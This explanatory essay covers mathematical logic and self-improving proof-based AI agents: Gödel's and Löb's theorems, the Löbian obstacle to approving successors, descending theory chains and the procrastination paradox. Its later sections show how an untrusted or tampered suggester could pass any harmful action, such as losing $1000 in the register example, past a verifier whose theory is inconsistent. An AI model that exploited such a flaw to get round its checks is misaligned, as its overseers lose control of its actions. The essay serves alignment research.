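# Why axioms that are too weak or too strong can fail to fix a self-improving agent's goals

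## Formal theories and agents that act only on proofs

A self-improving agent is a program that can rewrite its own code or build another program to carry on its work. Some proposed designs let such an agent change itself only after it has proved, from fixed axioms, that the change serves its goal. An agent of this kind is called proof-based, and its successor is its next version or any other agent it builds. Designers hope these agents will have value stability, meaning that the thousandth version will still have the goal that programmers gave the first. How far axioms can secure this is partly a question of mathematical logic, and theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and Martin Löb published in 1955 bear on it directly.

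In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described how an agent's methods of reasoning about its successors can be too powerful or too weak. Methods that are too powerful lead to contradictions, and the agent may then rewrite itself in plainly bad ways. If the methods are too weak, the agent cannot justify even plainly good rewrites.

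Older formal models of agents avoid the difficulty by leaving out self-reasoning. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, stands outside its environment and assumes that its later versions will go on maximising expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Fallenstein and Soares start from a different model, proposed by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent and its later versions are part of the world. Such an agent can evaluate a radical redesign with the same tools it uses to evaluate leaving its code alone. But it has to convince itself that its later versions will behave well, and formal systems that reason about themselves often run into trouble. Russell's paradox, the halting problem and Gödel's theorems all arise from self-reference.

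In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a property "tiles" if agents keep it over time. An agent tiles when it approves successors with the same design and goals, and those successors do the same, like a tile repeated across a floor. The study of tiling began with proof-based agents, and following it takes a little logic.

### Axioms, proofs and truth

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms with rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* includes in its definition of a formal system the requirement that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A machine can therefore check a proof with a short program, even when the proof is hard to find. Logicians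 write T ⊢ φ for "the theory T proves the formula φ", and T ⊬ φ for "T does not prove φ".

Two theories come up constantly. Peano arithmetic, or PA, has a handful of axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x+1)) → ∀x φ(x)

In words, if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction is a schema that yields one axiom for each formula φ, so PA has infinitely many axioms, though a machine can still recognise each of them. The other theory is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics. ZFC is stronger than PA because, once numbers are translated into sets, it proves everything PA proves and more.

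A theory is consistent if it never proves both a formula and its negation. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every formula in its language. A theory is sound if it proves only true statements, where a sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds for the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every sound theory is consistent, because truths never contradict one another, but some consistent theories are not sound.

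Gödel turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers by assigning a code number to each symbol, formula and list of formulas. The claim "x codes a proof in T of the formula with code y" then becomes a relation between two numbers. A computation can check this relation, and PA can prove or disprove it for any two particular numbers. We write □φ for the sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in T". The consistency of T can then be expressed as the arithmetical sentence ¬□(0=1), written Con(T), which means that no number codes a proof in T that 0 equals 1. Computer programs are also finite strings of symbols, so an agent whose theory contains arithmetic can use the same coding to prove things about its successor's program.

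In a formal theory, "some number" need not mean a standard number, one reachable from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times. The axioms of PA fit the standard numbers, but they also fit larger structures that contain all the standard numbers plus other elements, called nonstandard numbers. Adding more axioms in the same language never rules out all such structures. A theory may therefore prove "some number codes a proof of φ" when no standard number does. In any structure that fits such a theory, that number is nonstandard and does not decode into a proof that anyone could write down.

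### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern theories whose axioms a machine can recognise and which contain a modest amount of arithmetic. The first, in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, is that every consistent theory T of this kind leaves some sentence G undecided:

T ⊬ G and T ⊬ ¬G

Gödel's example is a sentence G constructed so that T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, which makes G true exactly when T does not prove it. A sentence is undecided only relative to a particular theory. Adding G to T as an axiom makes G provable, but the enlarged theory has its own undecided sentence, and repeating this step never produces a complete theory.

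The second theorem concerns one particular sentence. If T is consistent, then

T ⊬ Con(T)

A consistent theory T of this kind does not prove its own consistency, but another theory may prove T consistent. For example, ZFC proves Con(PA), and Gerhard Gentzen proved it in the 1930s using an induction principle that goes beyond PA. Because an inconsistent theory proves every formula, T is consistent if there is any formula it does not prove. T itself proves this implication, so a consistent T never proves that any particular formula is unprovable in T. An agent reasoning in T therefore cannot establish that its own search for a proof will fail.

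Löb's theorem grew out of a puzzle. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 what follows about a sentence that asserts its own provability, and Löb, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, answered three years later with something much more general:

T ⊢ □φ → φ if and only if T ⊢ φ

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T already proves φ. The converse is trivial. People are surprised by how rarely T can prove such a statement. Goodstein's theorem provides an example. It states that certain sequences of whole numbers always come down to 0, though they may first climb enormously. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot. PA therefore cannot prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds" either, though anybody who trusts PA readily accepts that conditional.

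The formulas □φ → φ, one for each φ, make up the reflection schema for T. Together they are the closest T's language can come to expressing that T is sound. No single sentence in that language can express this because, as Alfred Tarski proved, no formula in the language of a theory like T defines truth for that language. The theory T+1 is T with all these formulas added as axioms. One of them, □(0=1) → 0=1, amounts to Con(T), which is why the second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's as a special case. A designer would also like a self-improving agent to know that the schema holds for its own reasoning. The forum post *AI reflection problem*, which responds to a 2011 talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Berkeley institute, describes this goal as having the agent understand that whatever it proves is true.

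### Stronger theories, true and false

Löb's theorem is a reason to consider a stronger theory, but a stronger theory is by definition just one that proves more, and the additional theorems may be false.

The theory PA+Con(PA) adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and PA+¬Con(PA) adds the axiom that it is not. PA proves neither axiom, so both theories are stronger than PA. Both are also consistent, assuming that the axioms of PA are true of the standard numbers, which hardly any mathematician doubts. PA+Con(PA) is consistent because all its axioms are true. PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent because, if adding ¬Con(PA) produced a contradiction, PA alone would refute ¬Con(PA) and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

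Still, ¬Con(PA) is false. A theory that contains it proves that some number codes a PA proof of 0=1, but also proves, for each standard number, that that number does not code such a proof. This does not make the theory inconsistent, because no finite proof can cover every standard number case by case. Only a nonstandard number could code the proof that the theory says exists.

A program that lists the proofs of PA one by one and halts when it reaches a proof of 0=1 will run forever, but PA+¬Con(PA) proves that it halts. An agent that reasoned from PA+¬Con(PA) could produce a valid proof in favour of a plan that succeeds only if the program halts, and it would never find a contradiction that revealed the error. The axioms behind an agent's decisions therefore need to be more than consistent.

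### The suggester and the verifier

Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that makes one observation, o, and then takes one action, a, each from a finite list. An action includes both what the agent does in the world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the state in which it leaves its own code, so choosing an action includes choosing whether to rewrite itself. A function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action a after observing o. This function contains nearly all of the agent's model of its environment. The agent never has to calculate the values of EU, but EU must be defined in the language of set theory so that a theory T, such as ZFC, can prove theorems about it.

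The agent has two working parts and a default. The suggester may be very clever, and nobody has to trust it. The verifier is simple, and everything depends on it. The default is a fallback action for each observation. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, describes the same division of labour, which works as follows:

1. The agent observes o.
2. The suggester either reports failure or returns an action a together with a purported proof, in T, that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f), where f is the fallback action for o.
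3. The verifier checks the proof line by line.
4. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. In every other case it takes action f.

The inequality in step 2 is called the target theorem. The term comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

Suppose that an agent of this design runs a greenhouse, and its fallback is to leave the vents as they are. The suggester proposes a single action that opens the vents and installs a faster scheduling routine. If it attaches a valid proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of leaving the vents alone, the agent goes ahead. If the suggester is faulty or an intruder has tampered with it, and the proposed routine would ruin the crop, then no valid proof of the target theorem should exist. The verifier rejects any purported proof the suggester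 offers, and the vents stay as they were.

If the theorems of T are true, the agent does at least as well as it would have done by taking the fallback action. Either it takes the fallback and does exactly as well, or it takes another action for which T has proved the inequality, and the inequality holds. This argument requires T to be sound, at least for statements of this form. Consistency is not enough, as PA+¬Con(PA) illustrates. The designers make the argument in ordinary mathematical prose, outside T, where they are free to believe that T is sound.

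Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, described the aim of AI safety as a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". Fallenstein and Soares assign the first half of that aim to the suggester and the second half to the fallback and the verifier. A fallback of "do nothing" is unlikely to destroy the world, though nobody can write down a fallback that solves the world's worst problems.

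An agent with this design gives up some good actions in exchange. It accepts any action that provably matches the fallback, without looking for the best one, so Soares calls such agents "meliorizing." It also rejects good actions that it cannot prove are good. Soares notes that only some safe successors are provably safe.

### Three things that axioms might fix

Saying that axioms constrain an agent may mean that they constrain what it can prove, what it may do, or what it wants. The axioms of T, together with the rules of inference, determine everything the agent can prove. What it may do depends on those theorems and on a rule in its code that allows no action except the fallback without a valid proof of the target theorem. The definition of EU, which Fallenstein and Soares specify separately from T, determines what the agent wants.

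T and EU can be changed separately. If two agents share the same T, but EU rewards stored grain in one and cured patients in the other, T will justify quite different actions in each. Adding a true axiom to T may let an agent justify actions it could not justify before, without changing how it ranks outcomes. If T is inconsistent, however, it proves the target theorem for every action, so EU no longer restricts what the agent may do, even though its definition is unchanged. A suggester that has found the contradiction can then get any proposal past the verifier and so control the agent's actions, although the design was supposed to make trusting the suggester unnecessary.

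False but consistent axioms do less obvious damage. They may let T prove that an action is at least as good as the fallback when it is worse, and the agent then behaves as though it had some other goal. T alone also doesn't keep EU the same from one version of the agent to the next. A successor may have a different utility function, because the target theorem requires only that installing the successor score at least as well as the fallback by the current agent's EU.

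Axioms therefore affect the agent's goals indirectly. They determine which claims about EU the agent can prove, and the verifier uses those proofs to decide what the agent may do. Any stability the goal has must come from this arrangement as a whole.

### Why designers wanted proof

A self-improving agent might modify itself thousands of times, and small risks add up. Suppose each modification has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of wrecking the agent's goals. The chance that at least one modification wrecks them is about 63 per cent after a thousand modifications and close to certain after ten thousand. Better testing lowers the risk of each modification, but the total risk still climbs toward certainty as modifications accumulate.

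In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) says he is interested in proof because it adds no new chance of error at each step, and he disclaims any search for a feeling of absolute safety. A proof is as strong as its axioms. If the axioms are true, every theorem is true, the ten-thousandth as much as the first. If the designers have a 1 per cent doubt about their axioms, that doubt is still 1 per cent after the whole chain of modifications. Statistical testing lacks this property, and Yudkowsky considers it unsuitable for changes to the code that represents or interprets the agent's goals, where one mistake may be catastrophic.

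Proof removes only the risk of faulty inference. It does not protect against hardware errors, bugs in the verifier or a badly chosen EU, and the physical world has no known set of axioms to reason from. Yudkowsky responds to this last problem by arguing that self-modification, at least in its early stages, happens inside a computer chip, which behaves almost deterministically. Fallenstein and Soares similarly grant that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but they think it is a natural one for reasoning about source code, and they expect self-improving systems to use it wherever they need very high confidence. The case for proof is therefore good for claims about what a piece of code will do, but much weaker for the target theorem as a whole, because EU includes the agent's entire model of the world.

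One commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that the approach was worth the effort, arguing that there are so many unrelated ways to model a self-improving system that work on any one of them will probably prove irrelevant. One might as well study a chess program that tunes its own weights, or the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky conceded that the formal agents are very far from any realistic AI. But he argued that although a recipe for perfect chess with unlimited computing power is a long way from a working chess computer, someone who cannot give even the recipe is confused about the game. A precise model also lets critics state exactly what it cannot do. This defence justifies the model as a starting point but gives no reason to think that real systems will resemble it.

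Even within the model, the reduction in risk depends on a step missing from the designers' argument. They argued from outside T that one agent is safe. In a chain of ten thousand agents, each must approve the next through a proof, inside T, about a program that also acts on proofs.

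## Why axioms that are too weak block safe successors

The shortest chain of this kind has two agents, a parent called A1 and the successor it wants to build, called A0. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both agents reason in the same theory T and act only on proofs. A0 has the same goal as A1, and its verifier has no bugs. Anyone who trusts A1 has every reason to trust A0, but A1 cannot approve A0.

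### The step that A1 cannot prove

Two registers in a computer each hold a whole number. An agent earns $20 if it writes two numbers with sum 8 and product 12, earns nothing if it leaves the registers untouched, and loses $1000 for any other result. Let good(b) mean that the payoff from the registers is at least $0 after action b. Leaving them untouched is the fallback action, so good(b) is the target theorem that a proof-based agent must prove before it does b.

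A1 wants to build A0 and let it deal with the registers. It therefore needs a proof in T that the registers will pay at least $0 whatever A0 does. A1 can read A0's source code, and the obvious argument has five steps:

1. If A0 takes any action b other than the fallback, its verifier has accepted a purported proof of good(b) in T.
2. The verifier accepts only genuine proofs, so □good(b).
3. If □good(b), then good(b).
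4. If A0 takes the fallback, the registers pay $0.
5. The registers therefore pay at least $0 whatever A0 does.

A1 can prove steps 1 and 2 by inspecting the code, because they concern only how the program works. Step 4 follows from the payment rules. Step 3 infers that an action is good from the fact that A0 proved it good, and A1 cannot prove this step by inspecting A0. For each action b, step 3 is an instance of the reflection schema for T.

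If b is writing 2 and 6, step 3 is trivial because T proves good(b) by arithmetic. But if b is writing 3 and 5, the product is 15, the agent loses $1000, and T proves that good(b) is false. Step 3 then amounts to the claim that T does not prove good(b), and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent T cannot prove that about any formula. A1 has no reason to expect that A0 will ever find a proof in favour of 3 and 5, but A1 cannot prove that no such proof exists.

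A1 would build A0 mainly for the sake of actions whose value it has not worked out. Löb's theorem covers these as well.

### Why Löb's theorem holds

The proof uses three facts about provability in theories such as PA and ZFC:

- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. A proof is a finite object, and T can verify that it is one.
- T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Anyone with a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can join them and add one line to get a proof of ψ.
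- T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T can carry out the reasoning behind the first fact for itself.

It also uses a self-referential sentence. For any φ, Gödel's coding yields a sentence L with T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ), so L amounts to "if L is provable, then φ". Now assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. T then proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), from the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), because T has just proved line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by distributing □ over the implication.
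4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by distributing □ once more.
5. □L → □□L, by the last of the three facts.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. L, because line 7 is what L amounts to.
9. □L, because T has just proved L.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

So if T proves □φ → φ, it proves φ. The first six lines hold for every φ, and only line 7 uses the assumption. The argument does not depend on whether φ is true.

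Applied to A1, the theorem means that T proves "if A0 proved b good, then b is good" only for actions that T already proves good. If T proved this implication for all actions, it would also prove that writing 3 and 5 is good. So a proof-based agent cannot, in general, trust a successor whose theory is as strong as its own, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares met the same obstacle in the suggester–verifier design. Their successor makes a new observation before it acts, so the parent has to prove more. It must show that the successor's fallback, averaged over the observations it might make, does at least as well as the parent's own. It must also show from the code that, for each observation, the successor either takes an action supported by a proof or takes its fallback. Neither requirement is a problem in principle, but the reflection step then requires T to prove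 something that, by Löb's theorem, would let it prove that the new fallback is the worst policy available. If both agents use ZFC, the proof stops there and the agent cannot rewrite itself. In this model, keeping the present code also counts as choosing a successor, so a plan to keep it and decide later needs the same missing step.

A1 can still approve some successors despite this obstacle. It can approve a program that follows a fixed list of actions if T proves each of them good. It can also require A0 to submit every proof for checking before acting, so that A1 never has to trust a proof it hasn't seen. But this second approach requires A1 to keep running indefinitely, so it doesn't work for an agent that overwrites itself with its successor.

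### Why A1 cannot check every action in advance

In the register example, A1 can easily avoid the obstacle by simulating A0, seeing which numbers it writes, and proving directly that they pay $20. This works only because the problem is small enough for A1 to solve without help.

The general case falls under the Vingean principle, named after the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on how agents can reason about smarter successors, explains that an agent has to think about a smarter successor in abstract terms, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail "it would already be as smart as them". For example, if the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had been able to list its moves before its 1997 match with Garry Kasparov, they could have beaten him themselves. They couldn't, but they had good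 reason to expect its moves to be aimed at winning, because they knew how it chose them.

A1 also can't check the possible actions one at a time. If each register holds a 64-bit number, there are 2^128 possible pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a successor that works for years will also respond to observations that its parent never made. A1 therefore has to reason about all of A0's actions together, in statements that begin "for every action b". A1 can easily prove such statements about how A0 selects its actions, but it needs the reflection step to draw conclusions about what those actions achieve. The Vingean principle therefore prevents A1 from avoiding Löb's theorem in the way the registers seemed to allow.

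A designer could avoid the question by adding a rule to A1's code that approves any successor with the same verifier, the same T and the same goal. From outside, the rule looks safe exactly when T is sound. However, A1 would follow it without a proof that it serves the goal, and the rule would cover only the designs the programmers had thought of. A successor that used a faster method of checking proofs or was spread across many machines would need a new rule. The hope behind self-improvement was that the agent could judge such changes itself.

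### Successors with weaker and weaker theories

T cannot prove its own reflection schema unless it is inconsistent, but a stronger theory can prove it for T. In the simplest partial solution that Fallenstein and Soares discuss, which they take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, T0 is ZFC, and each theory T(n+1) consists of Tn plus the axioms

∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x))

where □ now means provability in Tn and there is one axiom for each formula φ(x). This is a stronger form of reflection than the schema □φ → φ, because a single axiom covers every number x at once.

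An agent that reasons in T7 can approve a successor that reasons in T6. It reads the successor's code as before, and the step from "the successor proved it" to "it is true" is now an axiom. The T6 agent can approve a T5 agent in the same way. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in plain ZFC and can't use this argument to approve an eighth. All of these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the axiom that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinity so large that ZFC can't prove it exists.

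Starting from a larger number delays the end of the chain of successors, but even starting from an infinite ordinal doesn't remove it. The ordinals extend the counting numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on, up through ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. Let Tω contain the axioms of every Tn with n finite. An agent that reasons in Tω can approve a successor in Tn for any finite n. But it has to pick one, say n = 1,000,000, and each later successor must then have a smaller n than the one before. An agent starting at ω+5 makes at most five rewrites before it reaches ω, and then it has to choose a finite number too. Every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain of successors is finite wherever it starts.

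The number of rewrites is finite but can be very large. With n = 10^100, an agent could approve more rewrites than any machine will ever perform, which may be enough for an engineer. But because each agent could approve only agents that reason in weaker theories, two copies that both reason in Tn could not approve each other, and a successor that turned out to be faulty could not approve restoring its parent from a backup. Fallenstein and Soares do not find the scheme satisfactory, and later work has looked for logics in which successors keep their strength.

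### What a weaker theory can no longer prove

At each step down the chain, the agent also loses the ability to prove some theorems. Goodstein's theorem clearly illustrates this loss if the chain starts from PA instead of ZFC.

The first term of a Goodstein sequence is written in powers of 2, with the exponents also written in powers of 2. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the second term. That term is written in powers of 3 in the same way, and replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the third. The base keeps rising by 1 at each step. The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence starting from 4, which is 2^2, continues with 3^3 − 1, or 26, and then 41, 60, 83, 109. It eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

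*Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) explains why every such sequence ends. Replacing the base with ω at each stage turns 4 into ω^ω, 26 into ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 into ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base from 3 to 4 doesn't change the ordinal, because ω replaces both, but subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. The ordinals therefore decrease at every step, even while the numbers grow. A descending sequence of ordinals must end, for the same reason that the chain of successors had to.

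For each particular starting number, PA can prove that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0, because a finite calculation establishes it. But PA cannot prove the general statement that all Goodstein sequences reach 0. Rathjen gives an elementary argument for this. Let ε0 be the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Suppose a simple program produced an endless descending sequence of ordinals below ε0. Padding the sequence so that it descends more slowly would turn it into a Goodstein sequence that never reaches 0. If PA proved Goodstein's theorem, it would therefore prove that no such descending sequence exists. Gentzen had shown that this implies Con(PA), so PA would prove its own consistency.

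Goodstein's theorem becomes provable one step up the chain. PA proves that, for every starting number x, PA proves that the sequence from x reaches 0. With the reflection axiom for that formula, it follows that every sequence does reach 0, which is Goodstein's theorem. Separate axioms □φ → φ for each sentence would not be enough, because they would prove the result for only one starting number at a time. According to *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024), the standard mathematical examples of truths that PA cannot prove are equivalent, over PA, to the 1-consistency of PA, which is the claim that every program PA proves to halt does halt. This claim is one case of the reflection axioms.

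Suppose an action is worth taking only if a certain program halts on every input. The program follows the Goodstein sequence from its input down to 0. A parent that reasons in PA with the reflection axioms can prove the action good and take it. Its successor has the same goal and perhaps much better hardware, but reasons in PA alone. It can't find a proof however long it searches, so it takes its fallback instead.

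The mathematical loss matters less in a chain that ends at ZFC, because ZFC proves Goodstein's theorem and what T7 proves beyond ZFC rarely bears on practical questions. The more serious loss is that the last agent in the chain can no longer use this argument to approve a successor.

### Agents that read only short proofs

The obstacle may apply only to idealised agents. A real verifier has limited memory and might reject any proof longer than a million characters, whereas Löb's theorem is about provability with no limit on length. The theorem's proof breaks down if one simply replaces □ with "provable in a million characters", because joining two proofs of that length produces one that is too long.

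This objection has some merit. The claim that no proof of 0=1 in T has n characters or fewer is finite, and a consistent T can prove it by checking every string of up to n characters. That proof is exponentially long, but *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reports that theories including PA and ZFC have proofs of such claims whose length is only polynomial in n. These proofs work by defining truth for formulas of limited complexity, which T can do even though it cannot define truth for all its formulas.

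This is enough for the registers. Suppose A0 had a proof of at most n characters that writing 3 and 5 is good. A short calculation in T refutes that claim, and adding it to A0's proof would give a proof of 0=1 only slightly longer than n. If A1 has proved that T contains no contradiction of that length, it can conclude that A0 has no such proof. A1 can then approve A0 after all, provided it can read a long enough proof.

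That proviso is demanding. Harvey Friedman showed that the proofs in question must have length at least n^ε, for some fixed ε > 0. For certain proof systems, *Incompleteness in the finite domain* gives a lower bound of order n/log² n, which is close to the best known upper bound, proportional to n for suitable theories. To vouch for its successor's proofs up to some length, the parent therefore needs a proof of nearly that length. It could not approve a successor this way if the successor's limit were vastly greater than its own.

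A stronger successor would be even harder to approve. Suppose A1 reasons in T and its successor A0 in T+Con(T). According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), T can again prove that A0's theory has no proof of a contradiction up to n characters long, but the only known general method is the exponential search. The paper conjectures that no proofs of polynomial length exist.

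A1 also cannot prove the claim once for all lengths and reuse the proof. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains why. If T had one proof covering every n, substituting a particular n would give a proof of that case whose length grows only with the number of digits in n. For large n, that proof would be shorter than the lower bound allows. This argument is another proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

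Designers would want a reusable proof, though, so that they could analyse one design with an adjustable limit instead of starting again at every upgrade. A version of Löb's theorem from Critch (2016) then applies again. It concerns a claim p(k) about a number k, and a length limit f(k) that grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k. If T proves that, for all sufficiently large k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then T proves p(k) itself for all sufficiently large k. When p(k) is the claim that writing 3 and 5 is good with the limit set to k, a consistent T does not prove p(k) for all sufficiently large k, so it cannot prove the general statement of trust either.

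The peer-reviewed version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), lists theorem provers and formal verification software among the systems the result applies to. MIRI's *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* concludes that bounded agents face obstacles to reasoning about themselves similar to those unbounded agents face. This conclusion is right for a design that leaves the limit open. With one fixed limit, A1 can sometimes supply the missing step with a longer proof, but an agent that keeps improving will want to raise the limit, and the extra proof length needed grows each time it does.

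## How axioms that are too strong approve bad actions

A designer could avoid these workarounds by giving the agent the step it cannot prove. Let T* be the theory that consists of ZFC and, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x))

where □ means provability in T* itself. The theories T1, T2 and so on in the descending chain have axioms of the same shape, but the axioms of each one cover only proofs in the theory below it. The axioms of T* cover T*'s own proofs, so an agent that reasons in T* can trust any successor that also reasons in T*.

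The definition looks circular because the axioms of T* mention T*. Fallenstein and Soares note that the diagonal lemma, which also yields self-referential sentences such as L, makes the definition legitimate, because the program that lists the axioms can refer to its own code. Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, recorded a similar result for an infinite sequence of theories in which the axioms of each theory mention the next. T* is therefore well defined, and the problem is what it proves.

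### The rewrite that now passes

Suppose the greenhouse agent is considering an action a that installs a successor. The successor will make an observation o′ and respond with an action d(o′) that the parent cannot predict. Its fallback for that observation is f′(o′). Fallenstein and Soares write the value of installing it as

EU(o, a) = P(∗)·EU∗ + Σ P(o′)·EU′(o′, d(o′))

The sum is over the observations the successor might make, and EU′ is expected utility at the moment the successor acts. The first term covers the chance P(∗) that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, for example because somebody damages the computer, and the successor cannot observe and act normally.

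Set that term aside, and let the next morning be hot with probability 0.6 and cool with probability 0.4. If the successor's fallback is worth 0.8 on a hot morning and 0.6 on a cool one, it is worth 0.72 on average. The parent's own fallback is worth 0.70. The rewrite is therefore acceptable even if the successor never does anything except fall back, and the parent only has to show that the successor's actual choices are no worse than that:

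for every o′, EU′(o′, d(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′))

The parent can prove from the code that, for each o′, the successor either takes its fallback, which makes the two sides equal, or has found a proof in T* of the inequality. In the second case, the inequality follows from the new axiom. T* therefore proves that the rewrite is worth at least 0.72, and the verifier accepts it. The designers made this argument informally for the first agent, and T* can now carry it out formally.

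### A contradiction in ten lines

The new axiom has an instance for every formula, including 0=1. The instance □(0=1) → 0=1 is equivalent to Con(T*), so T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T* is inconsistent.

The contradiction is easy to find by taking φ to be 0=1 in the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem. The assumption that line 7 needs is now an axiom, and line 10 is 0=1. In this case, L amounts to "T* does not prove L", Gödel's original example. The full formal proof, with every code number spelled out, would be very long, but a suggester with a logic textbook could generate it mechanically.

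*AI reflection problem* raises the question of whether such proofs of contradictions existed all along and, if so, why they did no damage before. If ZFC is consistent, they did not exist, because every proof of 0=1 in T* must use one of the new axioms.

Any formula follows from 0=1 in one further step. The suggester can therefore propose writing 3 and 5 in the registers and attach a proof of 0=1 followed by the target theorem. The verifier finds only axioms and valid steps, so it accepts the proposal and the agent loses $1000. T* also proves, by simple arithmetic, that writing 3 and 5 is bad, but the verifier checks only the submitted proof. If it also searched thoroughly for refutations, it would reject every proposal, because T* refutes every target theorem too, and the agent would be left with its fallback.

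The instance about 0=1 is of no use to the agent anyway. A designer might therefore drop it and add to ZFC only the instance that the greenhouse proof used, in which φ(o′, a′) is the inequality

EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′))

This plan fails because Löb's theorem applies to one formula at a time. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the theory would prove this inequality for every observation and every action. According to the theory, then, anything else the successor might do is at least as good as the new fallback.

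Conversely, if no action is worse than the fallback, then any proof that an action is no worse than the fallback has a true conclusion. The trust axiom for this one formula therefore adds exactly the same theorems to ZFC as the assumption that no action is worse than the fallback. In the register example, arithmetic refutes that assumption, so the theory is inconsistent. Where ZFC cannot refute it, the enlarged theory still approves every action, but it is consistent, so no contradiction will ever reveal the fault.

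### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky described a more intuitive form of the problem in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a report from a December 2013 workshop. MIRI announced the report in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). Fallenstein and Soares work through a version of this problem for the suggester–verifier design.

An agent's goal is for somebody to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. Pressing is the fallback and has value 1. Waiting has the value of whatever the agent does at the next step, and never pressing has value 0.

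Reasoning in T*, the agent can prove the following:

1. If this version waits, the next version will have the same code and the same choice.
2. The next version will either press the button or wait, and it will wait only if its verifier has accepted a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing.
3. If it presses, the agent has achieved its goal.
4. If it has such a proof, then by the trust axiom waiting really is at least as good as pressing, so some later version will press the button.
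5. Either way, some later version will press the button, and waiting now is at least as good as pressing now.

Line 5 is the target theorem for waiting. The suggester submits the proof, the verifier accepts it, and the agent waits. Every later version can use the same proof and also waits, so no version ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares compare the agent to a person who keeps planning to do some work later.

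Each version's confidence rests on the next version's confidence, and nothing supports the whole series. The forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* rebuilds the example for agents that reason with probabilities, and one commenter there compares the argument to an induction that has a step from each case to the next but no base case. The agent's method of valuing waiting has the same gap. Waiting is worth whatever the next version's choice is worth. If every version waits, this rule reduces to "waiting is worth what waiting is worth", which a value of 1 satisfies as well as a value of 0.

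A deadline provides the base case. If the button does no good after step 100, the hundredth version cannot leave the job to a later one. The designers don't have to set the deadline at the start. The post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, about one proposed repair, describes a task that an agent must do eventually, but can wait a while before choosing a deadline for. This is like counting down from ω, where the agent must at some point pick a finite number.

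A small penalty for delay also removes the temptation to wait. If the agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking down before the next step, waiting is worth at most 0.999 and pressing is worth 1, so the target theorem for waiting is false and a sound theory will not prove it. More generally, the agent's goal can give events less weight the later they happen. One participant in the same discussion thought this would probably make it possible to prove that the agents behave optimally, but was unsure that people would want such a goal. Under it, a wonderful civilisation that dies after a large enough number of years is almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely.

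These remedies help only agents with sound theories. T* proves false target theorems as easily as true ones, so a suggester could still persuade the hundredth version not to press.

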